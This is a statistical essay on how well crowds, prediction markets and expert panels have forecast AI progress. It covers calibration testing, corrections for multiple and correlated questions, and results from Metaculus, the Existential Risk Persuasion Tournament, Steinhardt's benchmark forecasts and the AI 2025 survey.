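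A confidence interval for the size of the bias is more informative than a pass-or-fail test of calibration. With eleven Yeses and independent outcomes, the exact 95% interval for the chance of a Yes runs from 31% to 77%, so the forecasts were between 1 and 47 points too low. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, a rough interval runs from 24 points too high to 70 points too low, the maximum possible. This interval includes both perfect calibration and biases large enough to make the forecasts useless. *Evaluating probability forecasts* recommends confidence intervals because of a problem with large samples. Nobody is perfectly calibrated, so a test on enough forecasts will reject calibration even when the errors are too small to matter.

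A badly calibrated forecaster can also pass a test because opposite errors cancel. Bröcker (2008) stresses in *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts* that a uniform histogram is necessary but not sufficient for calibration. Arnold and colleagues found a clear example in forecasts of wind gusts for the German town of Schwerin. The PIT histogram for about five years of forecasts looked almost uniform. The e-value had exceeded ten million at the end of 2011, but it was close to zero by the end of the period. The forecasts had been biased in one direction through 2011 and in the other direction afterwards. Someone who expected too little AI progress before ChatGPT and too much after it could look just as well calibrated over the whole period.

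### Testing many categories

Analysts often divide a forecaster's AI record by subject to see where the forecasts go wrong. Metaculus lists eight subjects within its AI categories, from model capabilities to export bans. If an analyst tests a calibrated forecaster on each of eight subjects separately, and the results are independent with a 5% false-positive rate per test, there is a 34% chance that at least one test rejects calibration. A reliability diagram with ten bins has the same problem, because each 95% bar covers only its own bin. If the ten points are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one falls outside its bar even though the forecaster is calibrated.

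The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with eight tests and an overall level of 5%, each test needs a p-value below about 0.6%. The correction is valid even when the tests depend on one another, but it leaves little power to detect bias in small categories. Suppose 64 questions are split equally among eight subjects, every forecast is 30%, and outcomes within each subject are independent. At least seven of a subject's eight questions must then resolve Yes before the analyst can report a bias in that subject. If the true chance of Yes is 45%, this happens less than 2% of the time.

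The correction must also count unpublished tests. An analyst might try several definitions of an AI question, score forecasts at the close or averaged over time, and split the record at ChatGPT's release. Reporting only the combination with the most striking result has the same effect as testing many categories and reporting only one. The surest protection is to write down the categories and the scoring rule before the questions resolve.

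Averaging e-values across categories gives a single test of whether the forecaster is calibrated in all of them, and the test is valid however the categories are related. But averaging dilutes a strong result when most of the others are weak. If one of eight categories has an e-value of 13.3 and the rest have e-values of 1, the average is 2.5.

If one shared shock decided all eight tests, the chance of any false finding would be 5%, instead of the 34% for independent tests, but when one finding was false, all eight would be. Readers might take these as eight separate confirmations that the forecaster underestimated progress in capabilities, investment, hardware and five other subjects. The Bonferroni correction does not help if the analyst calculated each probability as if the questions within a subject were independent, because one year of fast progress can make all eight probabilities far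 too small.

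## What crowd platforms' resolved AI questions show

Between July 2021 and July 2023, four analyses scored Metaculus's forecasts about AI. Their conclusions differed on whether the crowd expected too much progress or too little, and whether it did better than chance. Most of the outcomes came before or soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the scores are dated. The disagreements still matter because nearly all the published error bars treat the questions as independent.

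### A shortage of milestones in 2021

Charles Dillon, a forecaster whose work Metaculus cites in its analysis, examined 259 AI questions in July 2021. Of these, 64 had resolved and clearly bore on the pace of progress: 41 yes-or-no questions, 16 about numbers and 7 about dates. Dillon scored the community prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious.

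Most of the 41 yes-or-no questions asked whether some development would occur within a few months. The crowd's probabilities added up to 17.5 expected developments, and 11 occurred. Dillon calculated that a calibrated crowd would see 11 or fewer 2.5% of the time if the questions were independent, but warned that they probably were not. His other figures allow a rough correction for correlation. A calibrated crowd's expected Brier score, the average of p(1 − p), was 0.2032, so the number of developments had a standard deviation of about √(41 × 0.2032) = 2.9. If the average correlation between outcomes were 0.05, the standard deviation would be 5.0, and 11 or fewer developments would occur about 12% of the time.

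The crowd's Brier score was 0.2027, almost exactly the score expected if its forecasts were well calibrated. An analyst who looked only at that score would have missed that fewer developments occurred than the crowd forecast, for the same reason that Spiegelhalter's test can miss a consistent bias.

The date questions show how counting only resolved questions can reverse a conclusion. Six of the seven that had resolved did so earlier than the crowd expected, which looks like faster progress than forecast. But 34 others were still open, including four that the crowd had given at least an even chance of resolving by then. Dillon therefore counted all 41. The crowd had given five of them at least a 75% chance of resolving by then, and only two of those five had.

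On the 16 numerical questions, eight results pointed to faster progress than forecast and eight to slower. Only two fell between the crowd's 25th and 75th percentiles, while a calibrated crowd would expect eight. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would get two or fewer about 0.2% of the time. One fast or slow year would have pushed most results the same way, so it does not easily explain misses that split evenly. The evidence from these 16 questions that the crowd's ranges were too narrow is therefore stronger than the evidence from the 41 that the crowd expected too much progress. Dillon called the evidence on direction weak.

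### How near to chance?

In March 2023, an independent analyst pointed out that Metaculus's community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 in the category "artificial intelligence", compared with 0.126 across all subjects. Both scores came from Metaculus's public track-record page and were averaged over the time each question was open. The analyst described the AI score as close to random, because always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

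The sample was too small to support this description. Using downloaded forecasts, the analyst calculated an average score of 0.230 for 33 AI questions. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the questions are independent, the 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.30. An average in that range could come from a useless forecaster or a fairly good one.

The analyst also checked whether accuracy correlated with 17 features of the questions, such as how long they stayed open and how much the forecasts moved. For the AI questions, one of the 17 correlations was significant at the 5% level, with a p-value of 0.039. If none of the features were related to accuracy, 17 independent tests would still produce at least one significant result 58% of the time.

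The community's average score on AI questions was 0.198 at resolution, but it was worse at earlier points: 0.240 six months before and 0.254 a year before. These averages cover 46, 21 and 13 questions respectively, because many questions had not been open that long. The earlier scores may be worse because forecasting further ahead is harder, because the questions that stayed open longer were harder, or by chance. For 13 independent questions the standard error is about 0.055, so the 0.254 average provides almost no evidence of how well the crowd forecasts a year ahead.

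Metaculus (2023) replied on 30 May with a larger set of questions. It combined four overlapping AI categories to get 64 yes-or-no questions with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 questions about numbers or dates with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users. It scored the community prediction and the "Metaculus Prediction", a second aggregate that gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result away from 50%.

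| Questions and score | Community prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no questions, Brier score | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 (always 50%) |
| 88 numerical and date questions, CRPS | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 (uniform distribution) |

Widening the definition of an AI question lowered the community's Brier score by 0.03, from 0.237 to 0.207, which is only 0.043 below 0.25. The second aggregate did better than the first on yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on the others. Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus and one of the reply's three authors, explained in a comment that the community had been overconfident on its worst numerical AI questions, so making those forecasts more extreme added to the error.

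Metaculus objected to calling 0.207 near chance because even a forecaster who knows the exact probability scores worse than that, on average, on questions with a probability between about 30% and 70%. This is correct, but it does not establish whether the AI questions were that hard. Metaculus suspected that they were harder than most.

Metaculus did not publish the spread of the 64 scores, so the standard error of the 0.043 gap between the crowd and a constant 50% forecast depends on an assumed standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and independent questions, the standard error is 0.025 and the gap is 1.7 standard errors. If the questions instead form eight clusters of eight with a correlation of 0.3 within each, they carry about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the gap is 1.0 standard error. The record suggests that the crowd is better than a constant 50%, but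 the gap would not be significant in a conventional two-sided test in either case.

### Two simulations and two effects of correlation

Metaculus supported its reply with two simulations. Correlation between outcomes strengthens the main finding of one and weakens that of the other.

For the yes-or-no questions, Metaculus resampled the outcomes, treating them as independent. A perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulated records. If outcomes are correlated and most forecasts are on the same side of 50%, the simulated scores vary more, which makes 0.207 even less surprising.

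In a simplified example, a crowd gives 25% to each of 64 questions, so it expects 16 to resolve Yes. If 18 or 19 do, its Brier score is about 0.207. If the crowd is calibrated and outcomes are independent, the chance of 19 or more is about 23%, close to the figure Metaculus found. With an outcome correlation of 0.1, that chance rises to about 36% under the beta-binomial model. Metaculus was right that it could not reject calibration, and allowing for correlation makes rejection even harder.

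But Metaculus then reasoned that if the data cannot rule out perfect calibration, nobody can conclude that the crowd is near chance. Forecasts can be both, since a constant 50% can be perfectly calibrated and exactly at chance. If a test is too weak to detect miscalibration, passing it is also no evidence that the crowd's forecasts were informative.

Correlation weakens the case against chance. Suppose the 64 events in the simplified example were really independent coin flips, so that the forecasts of 25% were worthless. Eighteen or fewer would then resolve Yes about once in three thousand attempts. With an outcome correlation of 0.1, it would happen more than 10% of the time. (Showing that forecasts lean the right way is easier than showing that they beat a constant 50%, because an overconfident forecaster can lean the right way and still lose points.)

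Metaculus resampled the 88 numerical and date questions and estimated a probability of less than 0.1% that luck could bring the crowd's score down to the uniform baseline. On a normal approximation, the 0.076 gap between the crowd's score and the baseline is therefore at least 3.1 standard errors. Positively correlated scores make the true standard error larger than this resampling suggests, so correcting for correlation here weakens the evidence that the crowd beat the baseline.

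A design effect of 3.5 would raise a probability of 0.1% to 5%, so the crowd's lead over the baseline would still be significant at the 5% level if the 88 questions carried only as much information as 25 independent ones. But a correlation of just 0.03 between every pair of questions would be enough to reduce them to 25. The result may withstand a larger design effect, since Metaculus published only an upper limit on the probability. In 2024, Metaculus warned that treating the questions in a single-topic tournament as independent risks overstating statistical significance.

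The baseline is a bigger problem than the sample size. A uniform distribution treats every value in the question's range as equally likely, including values far from recent ones. Someone who knows last year's number and expects modest growth can easily beat it. The result shows that the crowd knew something about the quantities, but not that it knew more than a simple extrapolation would have shown.

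### The tournament of 2020 to 2023

The 88 questions overlap with those in a tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, commissioned from Metaculus. Prieto's July 2023 analysis covered the 69 tournament questions that had resolved, all of them numerical. The tournament's prize money might have encouraged more careful forecasts. Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction rather than the community prediction.

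The forecasts scored an average of 0.70 bits above a uniform distribution. Each extra bit means that the forecast gave twice the probability density to the true value. The average for all of Metaculus's resolved numerical questions was 2.17 bits. Prieto concluded that the forecasts narrowly beat chance and did worse than usual for the site.

Both parts of that conclusion need qualifying. The individual question scores Prieto published have a standard deviation of 2.2, so if the questions are independent, the average is 2.7 standard errors above zero. The average is also sensitive to single events. The same spike in graphics processor prices affected two questions, which scored −8.1 and −5.7. Without them, the average would be 0.93.

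Mühlbacher questioned the comparison between AI questions and the rest of Metaculus. Many AI questions stopped taking forecasts more than a year before resolution, which is unusual on the site, so Prieto's choice to score forecasts at closing time put AI questions at a disadvantage. Mühlbacher also objected to the use of another figure, that about 70% of the forecasts beat a uniform distribution. Even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats a uniform distribution only two-thirds of the time, because it must give rare sums a low probability. Prieto agreed that anyone with a more informative starting point than a uniform distribution should use that as the baseline.

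Prieto found no sign that forecasts were less accurate when more time passed between a question's closing and its resolution, but the data were too limited to show whether they were. The 95% interval for the effect of each extra day was −0.002 to 0.002 bits. Over the 550 days separating the shortest horizons from most of the long ones, that allows a loss of up to 1.1 bits, which is more than the tournament's average score.

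### Do the differences between categories survive?

Prieto measured bias using each result's PIT value, its position in the forecast distribution, oriented so that an average above 50% means progress was faster than forecast. Across all 69 questions, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject a uniform distribution of these values at the 5% level. But progress on benchmarks was faster than forecast, while growth in computing and in the number of machine-learning papers was slower.

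He tested the differences with ordinary confidence intervals and a regression. In the regression, each of the other three categories differed from benchmarks with a p-value below 0.01, although the separate intervals for benchmarks and economic indicators overlapped by two points. Neither method allows for clustering, which is needed because the 69 questions cover only about 30 quantities, most of them repeated for two or three dates.

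A recalculation from Prieto's data can treat each quantity as a cluster, with the small-sample correction and a t distribution:

| Category | Questions | Quantities | Average position of the result | 95% interval, independent questions | 95% interval, clustered by quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 13 | 63% | 52% to 74% | 48% to 78% |
| Machine-learning papers | 17 | 6 | 23% | 13% to 32% | 5% to 41% |
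| Computing | 10 | 5 | 24% | 8% to 40% | 0% to 53% |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 6 | 37% | 21% to 54% | 23% to 52% |

(The approximation for computing extends slightly below zero, which is impossible, so the table cuts it off there.)

With clustering, the interval for benchmarks includes 50%, so the evidence that forecasters underestimated them is no longer significant at the 5% level. Without two questions about the highest score on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the average is 67% and the clustered interval is 54% to 80%, which excludes 50%. Both scores were at the very bottom of the range that forecasters could use, so their position in the forecast is partly an artefact of that range. Keeping the two questions and excluding them are both defensible, so the evidence of underestimation is suggestive at best.

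The gap between benchmarks and papers is more robust, at 40 points, or about four clustered standard errors. A general acceleration or slowdown of AI would have pushed both categories the same way, so it cannot explain why they went in opposite directions, though separate shocks to each category could.

Correlated errors are clearest in the questions about how many papers would be published. Forecasts for computer vision, language processing and reinforcement learning in the year to January 2022 were all between 14% and 19% too high. Prieto noted that growth in language-processing papers was weak compared with earlier years, and that forecasters had expected exponential growth to continue. The question windows also overlapped, so a paper published in spring 2021 could count towards the six-month, one-year and two-year totals. The 17 questions may therefore reflect a single slowdown across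 six subfields.

The price spike lowered the average for computing, which rises from 24% to 30% without those two questions. The two worst economic forecasts were for the price of a technology-share fund and the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Both questions resolved on 14 February 2023, after a slump in share prices. The other eight economic questions average 46%, which is not evidence of bias.

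Benchmark errors had a different kind of common cause. In notes on individual questions, Prieto describes forecasters anchoring on the current record as months passed without a new one. On the question about COCO, a test of finding objects in images, forecasters put half of the probability between 57.3 and 57.6, but the result in June 2021 was 58.7. This habit links errors across benchmarks, but it is what a test of bias should detect, and it could persist because it comes from the forecasters rather than from one year's events. Most of the benchmark results were still within 5% of the median forecast, so the problem was often that the ranges were too narrow to contain an ordinary improvement.

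### Would the benchmark bias recur?

Mühlbacher asked Prieto how much of the difference between categories was a statistical artefact, and how likely Metaculus was to underestimate progress again if a comparable number of benchmark questions resolved in future.

Prieto answered that he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far. He gave no probability for the future because forecasters might have learned to expect more progress, or progress might slow, though he would not bet on a slowdown. He thought the evidence of bias in the other categories was much weaker, partly because the computing errors had temporary causes. Metaculus then opened a question on whether its community would keep underestimating benchmark progress.

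The tournament's own data give a partial answer, if the benchmark questions are split by resolution date:

| Resolution date | Benchmark questions | Average position of the result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 11 | 77% |
| January 2022 | 10 | 65% |
| February 2023 | 11 | 47% |

The underestimation was strong in the first batch and absent in the last. Forecasters seem to have expected too little change over a few months and enough, or too much, over two years. They could not have learned from the first batch's results, because the horizons in Prieto's data imply that all the questions had closed by about April 2021, before that batch resolved.

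Some of the record scores hardly changed between dates. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the best score was 90.94 on all three dates, so a single result settled three questions. It lay at the 88th percentile of the first forecast, the 35th of the second and the 11th of the third. Someone who used only the first question would conclude that forecasters underestimated progress, but using only the last would lead to the opposite conclusion. The three batches also contain slightly different benchmarks, and averages over ten or eleven related questions are noisy, so the decline may be smaller than it looks.

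An earlier set of 34 resolved Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, showed no bias in either direction. A mixture of top forecasters and AI safety specialists answered them, and Prieto considered the set too small to divide into categories. In the AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025, which was not a crowd platform, results beat the median forecast on four of five benchmarks, though only by a small margin on two of those four. Epoch AI judged the median forecasts to be mostly on target. This evidence neither establishes nor rules out a stable tendency to underestimate benchmark results.

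### Platform scores from 2025 and 2026

Prediction markets have since produced far larger datasets, but recent studies of their accuracy rarely single out AI. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le sorted Kalshi's contracts into sports, politics, crypto, finance, weather and entertainment. On Polymarket, technology launches fell into a residual category that made up 42.5% of markets, which Le excluded from the formal comparison of the two platforms.

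Le fitted the kind of regression Cox proposed, in which a slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%. The slope was 1.83 for political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a week before they closed. For weather contracts in their last hour it was 0.69, meaning that prices were too extreme. Because calibration differs this much between subjects, a platform's overall calibration may not apply to its AI questions.

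The study also shows how much clustering matters even with millions of trades, because all trades in a contract share one outcome. On Polymarket, large political trades had a slope 0.28 higher than single-contract trades, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.54. When Le resampled whole markets, the interval widened to between −0.31 and 1.12, so the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. After adjusting the standard errors for clustering by event, Le also estimated that about half of the variation in slopes between groups of trades was noise. AI contracts would be a small fraction of such a dataset, so their intervals would be wider.

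Platforms are also hard to compare because each one asks different questions. To address this, the developer wasabipesto matched 931 markets in *Calibration City* that asked about the same events on Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. Kalshi led overall by a few per cent, but Metaculus did best on scientific questions. The published summary gives no separate AI score and no intervals for these differences. When a donor asked for a tracker of AI forecasts, wasabipesto agreed that AI should be a main subject of the site, but cautioned that the most important AI questions have long horizons and that past accuracy may not carry over to them.

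Other recent headline figures also combine questions on many subjects. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, scored 1,141 resolved markets from twelve years of trading on Hypermind, which had run the Open Philanthropy questions in parallel with Metaculus. The markets' average calibration error was below one percentage point. Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions in its early 2026 tournament to compare AI systems with professional forecasters, not to measure how well anyone forecasts AI. High trading volume does not help much either, because sports account for roughly 90% of the money traded on Kalshi, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026).

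These headline figures therefore don't provide a current score for AI questions to replace the 0.207 from 2023, let alone one with error bars that account for clustering. An analyst could calculate such a score from the platforms' public data, but should first compare AI questions with others on the same platform. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that early prices on Manifold overstated the chance of a Yes by about 8 percentage points on average, and that the gap shrank to 1 point near resolution. If most AI questions are about whether a milestone will arrive by some date, this general tendency would look like excessive optimism about AI. Dillon noticed a similar lean towards Yes in his earlier work on long-range Metaculus questions.

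Combining platforms adds fewer separate events than markets, because markets on different platforms can cover the same event. Kalshi and Polymarket both have markets on which AI model or company will lead at the end of December 2026. DeFi Rate, a trade site, reports that both settle on the same public leaderboard, two hours apart, though with different rules for ranking and ties. This overlap is useful for comparing the two platforms, because both crowds are forecasting nearly the same thing. But the two markets provide little more evidence than one would about whether crowds expect AI progress at the right speed.

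## Expert panels whose AI questions resolved in one period of fast progress

On a crowd platform, different people answer different questions, whereas an organiser who recruits a panel can put the same questions to experts and generalists and compare their answers. But all the panel's forecasts are scored against the same outcomes, so recruiting more people gives a better estimate of what each group believed without adding evidence about which group was right.

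### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, generalists with strong records on earlier questions, and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant.

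The groups differed more on AI. The institute gives the probabilities that each had assigned to four results:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams, school to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
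| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, these are presumably the probabilities given to a score at least as high as the one reached, since any exact score would be very unlikely. A calibrated forecaster's figures would then average about 50%. Both groups were well below that, so both expected slower progress than occurred. This measure doesn't penalise overestimates of progress, though, so someone certain of perfect scores on all three benchmarks would have 100% in each row.

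The climate results suggest another reason for caution about the experts' lead. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Four AI results from a period of fast progress cannot show whether the AI experts understood their field better or were just more optimistic about it.

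The mix of questions also affects the overall comparison. Individual forecasters did not beat either an algorithm that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not occur, or about quantities that change slowly. People who expect little to happen tend to score well on such questions, but the AI questions favored those who expected a lot to happen. With more AI questions in the tournament, the same forecasts might have put the experts ahead.

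### Four results or one

If the four AI results were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of their probabilities. For the superforecasters this is

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.000031,

or about 1 in 32,000. For the experts it is 0.0020, or 1 in 500. Their joint probability is about 65 times as high, so a reader who began with no preference between the two groups' views of AI would now be 98% sure that the experts' view was the better one.

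But the results may have depended on one another. The probability of all four occurring can't exceed that of the least likely one, the Olympiad gold. It equals that limit if the three benchmark results always occur when AI wins the gold. The joint probabilities are then 2.3% and 8.6%, a ratio of 3.7 to 1, and the same reader would be only 79% sure.

The common-factor model used earlier to test calibration gives values between these limits. In this model, all questions share one random draw, and r is the correlation between the questions' hidden scores. The last column gives the superforecasters' implied probability for the MMLU result, given that the MATH result occurs.

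| Hidden correlation r | All four, superforecasters | All four, experts | Ratio | MMLU result, given the MATH result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | 0.20% | 65 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 0.90% | 17 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.43% | 3.1% | 7 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 1.5% | 6.6% | 4.4 | 47% |
| Greatest possible dependence | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 | 77% |

As the last column suggests, the organisers could have narrowed the range by asking participants in 2022 what probability they would give each result if another had already occurred. General language models compete for the records on both MATH and MMLU, so learning of a very high MATH score should have raised participants' forecast for MMLU a good deal. A rise from 7% to between 25% and 50% would imply a ratio between roughly 4 to 1 and 7 to 1. That is moderate evidence for the experts' view, and far weaker than 65 to 1.

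Even this range holds only if both groups believed the four results were dependent on one another to the same degree. If the superforecasters thought the results would arrive together or not at all, while the experts thought them independent, the superforecasters' joint probability of 2.3% would be 11 times the experts' 0.2%. With the beliefs reversed, the experts' joint probability would be nearly 2,800 times the superforecasters'. The separate probabilities for each result therefore do not determine which group thought the combined outcome more likely.

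Averaging forecasts also creates dependence. Suppose one expert gives 40% to each of two results, another gives 10% to each, and both consider the results independent. The group's average is 25% for each result, and multiplying the two averages gives a 6.3% chance of both. But the experts' own probabilities of both results are 16% and 1%, which average 8.5%. Disagreement about how fast AI will progress makes a group's joint probability higher than the product of its separate averages, even if none of its members believes in a shared cause.

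### Whether either group was biased

The joint probability of 0.003% is not the chance that calibrated forecasters would do this badly. If four results all fell exactly at the median of a forecaster's distributions, the product would be only 6%, with no error at all. To test for bias, an analyst needs the chance that a calibrated forecaster would get a product at least this small. For four independent questions, that chance is

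x × [1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6],

where x is the product and L is −ln x. (This is the method the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for combining p-values. It treats each figure as uniform between 0 and 1 for a calibrated forecaster, which is only approximately true of the Olympiad question.)

The result is 0.8% for the superforecasters, which is fairly strong evidence that they expected too little progress. It is 13% for the experts, so four independent questions would not establish that they were biased.

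If the results were dependent, we can apply a Bonferroni correction by multiplying the smallest of the four probabilities by four, which gives 9.2% for the superforecasters and 34% for the experts. This correction is cautious, so the superforecasters' true figure probably lies between 0.8% and 9.2%. The experts' forecasts may also have been too low, as the institute suggests in its summary, but these four results are weak evidence of a general tendency.

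The institute also looked for a link between short-run accuracy and views on the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant. A short record would make any real correlation look weaker. If luck accounts for half of the variation in participants' measured accuracy, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.28. Participants can also share the same luck, because an unexpectedly fast period raises the scores of everyone who expected fast progress, whatever their reasons. The institute concludes only that short-run accuracy so far gives limited evidence about whose long-run views to trust.

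### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Epoch AI has suggested that one capability factor lies behind several benchmarks. Researchers could check this on the results of many models with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many scores. But even a strong common factor would not show that forecast errors are correlated.

Suppose an analyst compares models released over several years. Each model's score on a benchmark is the sum of a trend that everyone expected and a surprise. If both benchmarks follow the same trend, the correlation between their scores is

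[Var(trend) + Cov(surprises)] / [Var(trend) + Var(surprise)].

If the trend shared by the two benchmarks has a standard deviation of 20 points across the models, and the surprises on each benchmark are independent with a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation between the scores is 400/425, or 0.94. The correlation between the forecast errors is zero, because the forecasts already include the trend and only the surprises remain as errors. A factor analysis would find one dominant factor in these scores, but a forecaster's errors on the two benchmarks would still count as two independent results.

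Two benchmarks can also have negatively correlated scores across models and still beat their forecasts together. Among models released in the same month, for example, those that specialise in coding might be worse at mathematics. If an unexpected training method then improves both kinds of model, the best scores on both benchmarks will be higher than forecast. An analyst needs the correlation between these surprises, and can measure it only with forecasts made in advance for several separate periods.

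Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, examined how the best scores on MATH and MMLU rose in the year to June 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 set the MMLU record without extra training for the test. Researchers set the MATH record of 69.6%, up 18 points that year, by training GPT-4 further on step-by-step solutions. By Steinhardt's earlier reasoning, a larger and better model alone would have added about 6 of those points, and his main explanation for the rest was the format of the worked solutions. One model release therefore contributed to both records, but a good part of the MATH gain came from work on mathematics alone.

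Reasoning models achieved the Olympiad result of July 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. So the tournament's four AI results probably depended on at least two developments: the general improvement of language models after 2022, and the later training of models to reason at length. The second also helped with benchmarks such as MATH, so the two are not entirely separate.

### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

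Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned one of the earliest sets of formal AI forecasts. In August 2021 his research group offered prizes on Hypermind for forecasts of the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports the first round:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
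|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Three of the four results beat the forecast. The MATH and MMLU results were far into the tails of the forecast distributions, while the other two were within a plausible range. Hypermind's software contributed to the misses by limiting how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that this limit alone had put the MMLU result outside his 90% interval. He did not think it explained his miss on MATH.

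The largest miss was on the MATH benchmark, where forecasters expected far too little progress. Google's Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% in results published on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. If the question had resolved one day earlier, the same forecasters would have expected too much progress.

Other forecasters' misses on MATH add little evidence about how often such surprises occur, because they concern the same paper. Lifland's forecast was even further from the result than the crowd's. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score, and Minerva reached about the 75th percentile of that forecast four years early. These misses do show that the surprise was widespread among forecasters and not peculiar to Hypermind.

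The second round, which resolved in June 2023, had different results. Steinhardt had by then published his own forecasts, and the results for MATH and MMLU fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. Metaculus did slightly better. On Hypermind, the MATH result was within the expected range, but the MMLU result was again far outside it. Steinhardt had criticised Hypermind's MMLU forecast in advance, because its median was 72.5% and he calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%. His criticism is better evidence of a mistake than the result alone, because he identified the fault in the reasoning before anyone knew the outcome.

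After this round, Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the AI experts from the 2022 tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind. He acknowledged that the ranking was based on only two benchmarks. The tournament had not asked about 2023, so he judged its forecasts for 2024 against what Metaculus expected by August 2023. The later results agreed with his order for the experts and superforecasters, but they were not an independent test because they concerned the same two benchmarks.

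The timing of forecasts also mattered a lot. In the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, apparently because they had not taken Minerva into account. The experts may have done better because they had heard of it, so reading one paper a few weeks earlier could look like greater forecasting skill.

Others who cite this work tend to drop its caveats. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites Steinhardt for the finding that AI experts and superforecasters "systematically underestimated progress" on benchmarks such as MATH. But the far-tail misses it describes came from the first round on Hypermind, and Steinhardt's evidence about experts in that round was informal conversation. He thought experts had done fairly well when they gave formal forecasts.

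### The AI 2025 survey

Ten questions in the AI Digest survey resolved. Five covered benchmarks, three covered risk ratings, one covered the revenue of AI companies and one covered public concern about AI. The participants were experts in a loose sense. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

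Many forecasters also gave 80% intervals. Epoch AI found that these contained the result 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% of the time for revenue. About 77% of the 906 valid intervals across seven numerical questions contained the result. If all 906 were independent, the 95% interval for that share would run from about 75% to 80%. But they were all scored against the same seven results. Treating each question as a cluster widens the range to between 67% and 87%, and that still assumes the seven results are independent of one another. For a single question, the share is almost no evidence of calibration, since one surprising result can fall outside most people's intervals.

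The same problem affects Epoch AI's comparison of participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 with the other participants. The first group made more aggressive benchmark forecasts and scored slightly worse, with a p-value of 0.39. The t-test accounts for the chance that different people could have taken part, but not for the chance that AI progress in 2025 could have gone differently. Even with 40,000 participants and a tiny p-value, the test would show only which group did better on those five benchmarks in that year.

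The largest miss was on revenue. The median participant expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and they reached $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. Tripling that would still have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Everyone who started from the outdated number shared part of the same error, so their agreement is not evidence that they all believed AI progresses slowly.

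The three risk ratings also shared a source, since OpenAI decides them all. The median participant gave probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its ratings for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for model autonomy, respectively. All three rose. Under these forecasts, the chance of that was 12% if the decisions were independent and at most 30% if they were not, so the result was not very surprising in either case.

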